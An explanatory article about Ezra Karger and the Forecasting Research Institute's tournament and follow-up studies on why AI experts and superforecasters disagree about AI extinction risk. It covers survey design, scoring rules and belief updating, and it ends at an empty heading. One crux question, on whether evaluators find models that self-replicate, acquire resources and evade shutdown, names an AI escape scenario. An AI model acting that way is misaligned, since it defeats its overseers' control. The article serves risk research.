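# Ezra Karger on why superforecasters and experts disagree about AI risk

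## The tournament and the disagreement it found

Ezra Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate and useful. He runs FRI with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In 2022 he helped run a forecasting tournament on threats to human survival. The AI experts in the tournament put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-run questions about world events, put it at 0.38%. Both figures are medians, and participants had months to argue before settling on their forecasts. Karger and his co-authors have offered several explanations for the gap. His fullest spoken account is an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, which Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as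 *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

Karger is a superforecaster himself. After college he spent much of a year answering geopolitical questions for the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a government-funded forecasting contest. He began doing research with Tetlock later, around 2018 or 2019.

### Why and how FRI ran it

Karger and Tetlock applied for a grant in the summer of 2021. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had recently published *The Precipice*, which contains a table of his estimates. He put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 6 from all causes. Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is broader than extinction. Many people cited the table, although the estimates were one person's and covered several fields in which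 he was not a specialist. COVID-19 had arrived at about the same time as the book, and some people claimed to have predicted a catastrophe of that kind. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of many informed people's views on such risks but could not find one.

They also had a scientific motive. Most of the evidence on how to get good forecasts comes from questions where the true answer lies between 20% and 80%, which is not the case for extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes ordinary tournaments as a bad fit for the subject because the stakes are extreme, feedback on accuracy comes slowly, and early events that can stand in for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

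The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological risk results with FRI, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI risk results, reverses the two numbers but also reports answers from 88 superforecasters on the AI questions, so Williams's count must be right.

There are different reasons to trust each group. Tetlock identified the superforecasters in his earlier tournaments, where they gave accurate probabilities on questions that resolved within a year or two, such as the outcome of a foreign election or the price of gold. Nobody has tested that skill on events eighty years away or, to any great extent, on technical subjects like AI. The domain experts publish on or work in a single field of risk, such as AI, nuclear war or pathogens. They understand how the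 source of the risk works and know the latest developments in their field, but the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) chose them for that knowledge, not for a record of accurate prediction. On the 38 short-run XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups did about equally well, according to FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Karger says his team spent about six months on definitions alone. In the earlier literature, "risk from AI" could mean anything from people finding AI annoying to human extinction, and forecasters who have different events in mind cannot usefully disagree. In the XPT, "extinction" means a fall in the human population to below 5,000. "Catastrophe" means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or over 800 million people at today's population. Participants gave a probability for each by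 2030, 2050 and 2100.

Participants worked in four stages. First, each person forecast alone. Then superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the fields. After these teams had discussed and revised their forecasts, the organisers merged them, so that superforecasters and experts had to consider each other's arguments and revise again. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could update its own in response to anything new. Throughout, participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts. Few of them changed their minds much.

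Two features of the design affect how much confidence the results deserve. Everyone had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe, but each person received only a random selection of the 45 other questions, so some of the most interesting comparisons include only a few AI experts. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The forecasts for 2100

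These are the final medians. The experts are the AI specialists (about 30 people) in the two AI rows, the nuclear specialists (about ten) in the nuclear row, and experts from every field in the row for all causes.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap in percentage points | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 8 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 9.9 | 6 |
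| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5 | 6 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% | 0.4 | 7 |

(At one point in the podcast Karger gives 6% and 1% as the figures for AI. Those are the figures for extinction from any cause.)

The disagreements rank differently in the last two columns. On nuclear extinction, the groups are less than half a percentage point apart, but the experts think it is seven times as likely as the superforecasters do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes the groups as furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI and most similar on nuclear war. For extinction, though, the nuclear gap is nearly as wide as the AI gap when measured as a ratio. Experts put the chance of catastrophe from any cause at 20%, and superforecasters put it at 9%. This 11-point gap is wider than any in the table, but the experts'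 figure is only a little over twice the superforecasters'.

The disagreement also depends on the date being forecast. At longer horizons, the two groups' forecasts are closer as a ratio but further apart in percentage points. The experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.02% and the superforecasters put it at 0.0001%, a gap of about 0.02 percentage points and a factor of 200. For 2050, the forecasts were 1.1% and 0.03%, a factor of about 37. For 2100, the factor was 8, but the gap in percentage points was more than a hundred times wider than for 2030.

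Karger doesn't pick one, because he thinks the right measure depends on what the forecast is for. Ratios matter in any calculation that multiplies a probability by the size of a loss. If extinction would kill eight billion people, the experts' 3% chance means 240 million expected deaths and the superforecasters' 0.38% means about 30 million. A precaution that removed the risk would therefore be worth about eight times as much to someone who believed the experts as to one who believed the superforecasters. Two people who put the chance of some disaster at 50% and 60% are ten points apart, far more than the groups in the XPT were on AI extinction, but their cost-benefit calculations would come out much the same.

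Percentage points matter when the aim is to bring a risk below some absolute level. A government that wants the chance of an AI catastrophe to be under 5% has already met that goal if the superforecasters' estimate of about 2% is right, but has to cut the risk by more than half if the experts' estimate of 12% is right.

Karger stresses that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that both groups' forecasts could be too high or both too low. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural causes add up to less than 0.5%, about half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. Medians of separate questions need not add up, and there may be causes outside the list, but the gap is a reason not to treat these forecasts as precise to the second decimal place.

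### Where the two groups agreed

Experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same probability of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as an asteroid strike or a solar flare. The experts said 0.004% and the superforecasters 0.0043%, or about one chance in 25,000. This counts against the idea that experts exaggerate risks in general, which they might do because people who choose to study disasters may see them everywhere or be careless with small probabilities. Before the tournament, Karger thought experts might turn out to be more worried than superforecasters about everything.

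Karger takes this as evidence that experts do not inflate every risk, and that their estimates for AI and nuclear war must have a more particular explanation. The inference is sound but limited, because natural extinction is the only risk here with a usable base rate, meaning a record of how often such events have happened. Geologists and astronomers have data on impacts going back millions of years, so anyone who starts from that record will reach roughly the same estimate. The result shows that experts respect a base rate when there is one, but not how they judge risks that lack one, such as AI. FRI also found that participants who gave higher figures for AI tended to give higher figures for nuclear weapons and biological risks too, so a general tendency to see more or less danger may still affect estimates where the historical record is lacking.

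The groups also agreed, more than their headline numbers suggest, that AI deserves attention. Of the specific causes of extinction, superforecasters rated AI the most likely, at about five times the probability of nuclear war, though they rated nuclear war the most likely cause of catastrophe, at 4%. When Hadshar and FRI compared how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

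Given their gap on risk, the two groups were surprisingly close on the technology. Participants estimated when developers would first train and test a single AI system that could reliably pass a two-hour Turing test against a judge trying to expose it, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play. Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the median was 2046 for the AI experts and 2060 for the superforecasters, with wide and largely overlapping ranges (2029 to 2100 and 2035 to 2120). Only nine AI experts answered. The pattern was similar for when AI would have written three New York Times bestsellers, with 2038 for the AI experts and 2050 for the superforecasters. Karger concludes that both groups expected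 fast progress and that their real disagreement is about its consequences.

This is mostly right, though the definition of "advanced AI" in the first of those questions is fairly undemanding. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked about AI that could fully and cheaply replace human labour or would transform the world to a similar degree. The superforecasters gave that a 13% chance by 2070, and the AI experts gave it 20%. So the superforecasters expected AI that passes the four tests by about 2060, but thought this more capable AI was unlikely by 2070.

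The same survey offers a more direct check on whether timing explains the disagreement about risk. FRI told participants to assume that the more demanding kind of AI had arrived by 2070, and asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median rose to 1%, from 0.225% among the same people in the tournament. The AI experts' median rose to 6%, from 2%. Under this shared assumption, the ratio between the two medians falls only from about nine to six, and the gap in percentage points grows. The comparison calls for some caution because the survey question asked about extinction from any cause and did not define extinction. Still, these numbers make it unlikely that the groups differ mainly over when powerful AI will come.

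### Growth, and a split that may be smaller than it looks

Outside the questions on risk, Karger found some of the strongest disagreement on economic growth. Asked how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, AI experts gave a median of 25% and superforecasters 2.75%. Karger sees this as a key mechanism behind their disagreement about risk. Someone who believes AI will become very capable might expect those capabilities to feed straight into production and sharply raise output, or might expect firms and regulators to absorb them gradually and under control, so that no single year looks extraordinary. Someone who expects gradual absorption also has less reason to fear a sudden disaster.

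The 25% figure behind this explanation comes from only five people. When FRI asked the question again in a survey after the tournament, the median was 5% among 23 AI experts and 3% among 78 superforecasters, which leaves little disagreement. But the survey's results are inconsistent. It also asked for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which it defined as the same event, a year of growth above 15%. The AI experts' median was 15% and the superforecasters' was 3.8%, both higher than their medians for 2100. An event cannot be more likely by 2070 than by 2100, so at least some of the experts were evidently responding to the words "transformative AI" and not to the definition. The AI experts gave higher estimates under each wording, so there is probably a real difference, but it could be anything from less than twofold to ninefold.

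Later surveys, which used different questions and panels, point towards agreement on both subjects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, under a definition much stricter than the four tests of 2022. If that happens, the experts expected it in 2050 and the superforecasters in 2047.

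In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public about US economic growth. The median respondent in every group expected about 2.5% a year. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the experts' forecast rose only to around 4%. This does not settle the older question, because someone can expect 2.5% as the most likely outcome and still allow a one in four chance of an explosive year before 2100. But Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' disagreement about long-run growth came more from differing views on what highly capable AI would do to the economy than from differing views on how fast AI will improve.

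## Who took part, how they were asked and what they were rewarded for

Some of the gap between 3% and 0.38% could come from how the tournament was run. FRI decided who counted as an expert, asked people to estimate very small probabilities, and had no way to pay anyone for being right about 2100.

### Who signed up

FRI looked for experts by contacting university departments, company research labs and organisations that work on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. According to the sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, participants would work with superforecasters and compete on both accuracy and persuasiveness. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, a third settled disagreements, and FRI took 80. Of these, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and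 9 in climate, and 15 studied long-run risks in general. AI specialists got the most places because the tournament had more questions on AI than on any other subject.

In his 80,000 Hours interview with Rodriguez, Karger calls the expert group a convenience sample and says it does not represent experts in the US or the world. He also accepts the common criticism that his experts were younger than people usually expect and often had ties to effective altruism. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members see AI as a leading threat to human survival. About 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11%. People who already fear extinction are more likely to take up such work, so this probably raised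 the experts' median and made the gap wider than it would be with a broader group of AI researchers.

Karger points to two effects that work the other way, making the measured gap too narrow. The most worried experts may have preferred to work on reducing the risks rather than spend 50 hours forecasting them. And three superforecasters he tried to recruit told him they would not join because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger. Including both groups would have raised the experts' median and lowered the superforecasters' median.

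The three refusals hardly matter by themselves, because adding three very low forecasts to the 88 that FRI collected would move the median by only one or two places in the ranking. Refusals would matter if many more superforecasters stayed away for the same reason without saying so. The AI experts' median is easier to shift because there were only about 30 of them, but five more people with very high estimates would still move it by only two or three places.

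A similar calculation limits how much the ties to effective altruism could explain. Suppose that 42 of every 100 AI experts had such ties (the actual 42% figure covers experts in all fields) and that all of them gave forecasts above the median of 3%. Without them, the median would be the forecast that ranked about 29th from the bottom of the original hundred. So even on this extreme assumption, the ties could explain the whole gap only if more than a quarter of the AI experts had put the risk at 0.38% or less. That is possible, because the experts differed widely, but it would require strong selection.

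Karger says he is not very concerned that the most worried experts were missing, because his experts' figures are close to those in earlier surveys of experts. This is a fair answer to that worry, but it doesn't rule out the opposite bias, because people who take AI risk seriously may be more willing to answer any survey about it. Some of the earlier evidence was also thin. Karger mentions a conference survey, where people wrote down their forecasts quickly, and a few think tank reports.

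The surveys that Katja Grace runs at the research group AI Impacts provide a better check. They start from a defined population, researchers who have published computer science papers, and Karger wishes his own sample did too. But those researchers still choose whether to reply, and only about 17% did in 2022. The match with earlier surveys makes it less likely that FRI happened to pick unusual experts, but all the surveys could still be biased in the same direction. No such check exists for superforecasters, because nobody had asked them about extinction before.

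### Very small probabilities

FRI also asked 912 college graduates, recruited online, the questions about extinction. Their median forecasts were 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, both between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger first wondered whether he had learned anything by asking the specialists.

FRI then asked the same people again, this time for answers in the form "1 in X". It also showed them ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million.

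The lower figures are not necessarily better. In another follow-up, FRI removed the least likely events from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger suggests that they may have had little sense of what such small numbers mean, or that they may have used the bottom of the list to say the risk is very low. Either way, 1 in 30 million is weak evidence of what they believed. FRI also changed the examples and the form of the answer at the same time, so the survey can't separate their effects. Psychologists have found that the form of the answer alone can strongly affect estimates of unlikely hazards.

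Reference probabilities can also push estimates up. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that someone in the US will die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million, then changed her answer to 1 in 70,000 after he told her the figure for lightning. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. This is only one guess, and Karger says he does not know whether such help improves forecasts on average. Lightning was also a useful comparison because both are rare accidents with good records, and there is no obvious equivalent for extinction from AI.

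People can also use percentages loosely. Karger recalls Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, saying on a New York Times podcast that she was an optimist about AI and then putting the chance that it causes human extinction at around 15%.

If the tournament's participants had the same trouble, both medians could be too high. The experts' median might be further off, because superforecasters have more practice at putting numbers on their beliefs. An expert who thinks extinction is unlikely but worth worrying about might write 3% where a superforecaster with the same view would write 0.3%. In principle, this effect could easily explain the eightfold gap between the two groups, since the shift in the public survey was far larger.

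The experts' other answers count against this explanation. They put extinction from natural causes at 0.004% and extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.02%, so they were willing to use very small numbers when they thought an event very unlikely. The gap also remains when the probabilities are larger. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the median was 12% among experts and 2.13% among superforecasters, a difference that is hard to attribute to trouble expressing small probabilities. The public survey is a good reason to doubt the exact level of both groups' forecasts, but a weaker reason to doubt that they disagree.

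Nobody has settled the matter by experiment. At the time of the interview, FRI had not tried the reference probabilities on superforecasters or experts. Karger described a larger study, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, to test different ways of asking about unlikely events. Researchers can check accuracy on questions such as how many people die from lightning or falling fridges before moving to harder ones, such as the chance of dying from lightning fifty years from now. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some ways of asking seemed to give more accurate answers, but Karger did not know whether that would hold up. In 2025, FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work.

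### Paying for forecasts about 2100

For questions with answers by 2024 or 2030, FRI set aside grant money to pay bonuses for accuracy. It used a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. One common version charges a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If someone believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, their expected penalty is

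*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can change only the first term on the right, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

This does not work for extinction by 2100. Karger says this is because few people will care about winning $10 so far in the future. A more basic problem is that FRI could pay only if humanity survived, so the most profitable forecast would always be zero, whatever the forecaster believed. Even if forecasters could collect the money in every case, the formula above gives only a tiny penalty for mistakes about small probabilities. Reporting 3% when you believe 0.38% adds about 0.0007 to the expected penalty, while reporting 60% when you believe 50% adds 0.01, about fifteen times as much.

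FRI therefore asked three things on each long-run question about existential risk. Participants gave their own forecast, which earned no accuracy payment. They also predicted what the superforecasters would say and what the experts in that field would say, and FRI rewarded them for getting close, a method called reciprocal scoring. The idea is that if a group tends to be right, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the right answer yourself. The choice of group matters a lot. Karger gives the example of someone predicting a random New Yorker's view on a complex question, who might just say 50%.

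The figures of 3% and 0.38% come from the unpaid question, so both groups' answers could have been biased. Experts could have given a high number that fit their sense of why their work matters, and superforecasters could have given a low one that fit a reputation for not being alarmed, which would widen the gap. FRI did pay cash prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful, but someone could win one with a good argument for a bad forecast.

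Karger and his co-authors had tested reciprocal scoring on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions whose answers they could check. They paid one group of 500 nothing for accuracy, a second for being close to the truth, and a third for being close to a set of superforecasters' forecasts. The first group did worst, and the other two did about equally well. This is good evidence that the method gets people to think harder about questions on which superforecasters are known to be accurate. But if superforecasters share a mistake about 2100, reciprocal scoring rewards people for copying it.

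Questions about other people's answers can also cause confusion when researchers report the results. *Introducing LEAP*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), announced a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. A commenter on the announcement described an error involving a question of this kind, and FRI revised both the report and the announcement.

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, compares XPT participants by how well they predicted others' views. The best fifth of superforecasters at this put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy suggests that people who could predict others' views probably understood their arguments best, and that these people were less worried.

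That may be right, but people with low forecasts also had an easier task. A participant who knew nothing about the others might assume that everyone agreed with them. The true medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, so someone who forecast 0.4% would miss both by less than six percentage points, while someone who forecast 32% would miss both by at least 26. If the score counts errors in percentage points, the first person would seem good at predicting others' views without knowing anything about them. FRI also found that superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other superforecasters, but about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who often discuss forecasts together, so they may already know each other's views.

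### Forecasts that nobody will check

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, use the lack of feedback to explain why four months of discussion changed so few minds. They say this would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian, revising their beliefs as far as each new piece of evidence justified. It is less puzzling if people have limited time and attention and look for evidence that supports what they already think, especially when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome. Forecasters have a much stronger reason to look for mistakes in a forecast that will be scored in 2024 than in one about 2100.

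Their evidence is that people with strong concerns about AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and that these people overestimated others' long-run forecasts of AI risk.

Honest disagreement about the long run would produce the first pattern too. Someone who expects AI to improve at an accelerating rate and someone who expects it to level off can make nearly the same forecast for two years ahead and very different ones for eighty. In the interview with Rodriguez, Karger says that it is very hard to tell a flat line from an exponential curve near the start. His team found little difference between the short-run forecasts of the third of participants most worried about AI and those of the third least worried. The Forecasting Research Institute later found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run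 risk. So the people with high estimates were not careless forecasters in general. That fits honest disagreement as well as it fits the idea that they were careful only when someone would check.

The second finding is better evidence of a mistake, because they were wrong about something FRI could measure. But they were wrong about other people's opinions, not about AI. People often overestimate how much others share their opinions, and they can do this even if they have weighed the evidence on AI fairly. It would be more telling if they learned that others were much less worried than they had thought, had no reason to think those others were less informed, and still didn't lower their own forecasts.

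Looking for confirming evidence also requires an opinion to confirm, so it can more easily explain why two groups stay apart or drift further apart than why they first disagreed. It could widen the gap by raising the experts' risk estimates and lowering the superforecasters', and the theory sets no limit on how much.

The superforecasters could have the same fault, but both findings that Karger and colleagues cite in summarizing the evidence are about people with strong concerns about AI. Researchers could test for it by checking whether the least worried participants made unusually low long-run forecasts and underestimated everyone else's. They would have to compare forecasts as ratios, because a forecaster who goes from 0.38% to 0.001% moves by less than half a percentage point but cuts the estimated risk by a factor of 380. In ratio terms, the AI experts and the superforecasters disagreed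 most about extinction by the nearest date, 2030, and much less about extinction by 2100, which makes the theory harder to apply to the two groups as a whole.

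## Why debate did not bring the two sides together

FRI designed the XPT partly to see whether people who disagreed about extinction could persuade each other. When participants first forecast alone, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap fell by just over half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Both medians fell, so the superforecasters moved slightly away from the experts rather than toward them.

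In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger calls persuasion "largely a wash". The groups hardly converged on the short-run questions or on some of the other long-run risks. The gap on AI extinction narrowed, but the change is statistically significant at the 5% level only if every forecast is treated as independent, and the participants had spent months reading each other's arguments. Karger also thinks the experts may have been reacting to the news, because AI safety was getting more attention at the time.

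Many more experts than superforecasters dropped out. Karger accepts that this was a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds, because the experts who left might have changed theirs if they had stayed. He is less worried about the final medians, because the people who stayed changed little and he thinks the people who left would have changed little too, though nobody can check that. Dropout could also have lowered the experts' median without anyone changing their mind, if the most worried experts were the most likely to leave and the 6% and the 3% don't cover the same people.

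Participants also complained that the debate was thin. Damien Laird wrote that his team posted fewer comments as the tournament went on, and Peter McCluskey wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The blogger Scott Alexander did not blame the participants, but doubted that they could absorb the arguments about AI in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions.

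Karger read the discussions as they happened and found some excellent and others like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In one kind of exchange, an expert cited Toby Ord's estimates, a superforecaster replied that these were one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion stopped there. Karger replies to the critics that people can make this complaint about any study, and that no earlier study of these risks got as much engagement from experts and superforecasters. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the engagement was good enough. He also says he would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure.

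### A second attempt with 22 people

FRI tested the complaint in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Karger credits Josh Rosenberg with leading it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full results. They published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

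Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. All had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had stood out for the quality of their reasoning. The 11 members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected each to put the risk above 10%. It found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and through the wider effective altruism community. Because FRI chose people who disagreed strongly, the project can only help explain why such people disagree, not how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general.

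Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays making the case for AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two summarised each other's views. A moderator usually joined the call.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population stayed below one million, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so they did not clearly move towards the concerned group.

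Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

Participants in other adversarial collaborations also seldom concede. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports responses from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Nobody said the results had favoured their opponent. These are self-reports, and only from people who completed a project, so the true share who changed their minds may be lower.

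Fifteen of FRI's 22 participants changed their forecasts for some reason other than correcting a typo. By that count they did better than the scholars in the survey, but it includes tiny changes and movements away from the other side. The scholars also had an advantage because they had collected new data together, while FRI's participants could only exchange arguments about an event decades away.

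### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and Karger's team considered four explanations: the two sides had not engaged properly, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or their worldviews differed in ways that went beyond AI. Karger rejects the first two explanations and sees significant evidence for the last two.

To check whether participants had engaged with each other's arguments, FRI asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side. The two groups gave largely the same answers. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought many things would have to go wrong at once, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk was mostly theoretical. The sceptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) was unsolved and that competition would make developers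 careless.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against poor engagement, which is a better description than Karger's "we can reject this hypothesis". The researchers judged the match themselves. A harder test would be to have outsiders try to tell a sceptic's summary of the concerned position from one written by a concerned participant. Some participants said the other side still misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group. The sceptics had also already taken part in the XPT and finished with estimates below 1%, so FRI may have picked people who were unlikely to be persuaded. Still, the project fixed most of what critics had disliked about the XPT, and the gap hardly changed.

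### What could change their minds by 2030

If the two sides disagreed because they expected different things to happen soon, events would eventually settle the argument. FRI therefore looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's forecast of the risk. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and FRI collected quick forecasts on 33 of them. For each, participants gave the chance that the event would happen by 2030 and their forecast of catastrophe if it did. The researchers worked out the forecast if it did not happen, because a consistent forecaster's two conditional forecasts must average out to the present one:

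P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if no event).

A crux's value of information is how much a person expects learning the answer to change their own forecast. An alarming event scores low if the person thinks it almost certainly won't happen.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and would raise the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened, a rise of 0.9 percentage points. If it did not happen, the forecast would have to fall to about 0.091%, a drop of 0.009 points, to keep the average at 0.1%. The expected change, up or down, is therefore about 0.02 points (0.01 ×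 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.009).

A low starting forecast makes small numbers like this unavoidable. Someone at 0.1% cannot give more than a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or higher without contradicting themselves. FRI allowed for this by measuring value of information on a logarithmic scale, on which going from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than going from 15% to 18%. It also compared each crux with the most informative question possible, whether AI causes a catastrophe. In each group, at least half the people had a best crux with 5% or more of that question's value of information.

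The METR question was also the best one for bringing the sides together. Rosenberg and his co-authors illustrate this with the middle pair in their ranking, a sceptic they call Blake (0.2%) and a concerned participant they call Yael (22.9%). They report that learning the answer would shrink the gap between the two from 22.7 points to an expected 21.48. Karger rounds this to about one point of a 25-point gap.

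The pair's own forecasts imply a slightly smaller reduction than the published 1.2 points. The two would be about 30.3 points apart if METR finds the abilities and 19.2 if it doesn't. Weighting these gaps by the pair's combined 22% probability that METR will find them gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, a reduction of one point. The published figure seems to come from applying a percentage calculated on the logarithmic scale to a gap in percentage points.

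The one-point figure also combines two different expectations. Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance, and at that probability the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster does not expect their own forecast to fall on average. At Blake's 15%, the expected gap shrinks to 20.9 points. Nearly all the expected convergence therefore comes from Blake's view that the finding probably won't occur and that Yael will worry a little less without it. The question stays open until the end of 2030. As of late 2026, no evaluator is known to have declared all three conditions met.

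Apart from this question, the two groups' top cruxes had little in common. The concerned group would learn most from whether at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic would learn nothing from that, and would learn most from whether the XPT's superforecasters raised their median to 5% or more. Karger calls these trick cruxes because each asks people whether they would follow their own side. The median person in either group would learn nothing from some favourite topics of public debate, such as faster US growth by 2030 or a law requiring tests before release.

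Karger concludes that short-term expectations do not explain the disagreement, but he adds that FRI asked about one event at a time and that several surprises together might change people's forecasts much more. It is also unclear whether people can predict their own reactions, which is a reason to distrust the exact value of any crux. Concerned participants mostly expected new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but three later lowered theirs because of policy. When FRI asked the concerned group how they would react to two AI disasters with rising death tolls, their median forecast of catastrophe was 37% after about ten minutes of thought and 17% after about an hour.

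The two sides did expect different things by 2030. On the METR question, the concerned group gave a probability of 25% and the sceptics gave 1%. If METR did report those abilities, the median forecasts of AI risk would also be 25% and 1%. The gap in percentage points would be about the same as before, but the ratio would fall from 250 to 25. Near-term evidence could therefore remove much of the relative disagreement, but only through an event that the sceptics think will almost certainly not happen.

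### Near agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about longer periods and a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI. These included extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

| Outcome | Concerned group | Sceptics | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 20% | 0.12% | 20 | 167 |
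| Any of the bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 | 5 |
| Any of the bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

Karger reads this as a disagreement about timing, in which both sides are worried but the sceptics expect trouble later. Other answers support this reading. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Yet both groups put the chance of AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 at about 90%. The sceptics explained that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to use such systems widely. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

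Timing explains only part of the disagreement, because the 1,000-year question changed the outcome as well as the date. Counting milder outcomes by 2100 already accounts for most of the fall in the ratio. The sceptics thought AI could well make life much worse by 2100 but almost certainly wouldn't end it. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) led with the claim that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. That is correct only if "catastrophe" includes a long period of misery that nearly everyone survives. Nobody has a track record of forecasting over a thousand years, so the 30% and 40% figures may partly be guesses.

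### A slow world or a new species

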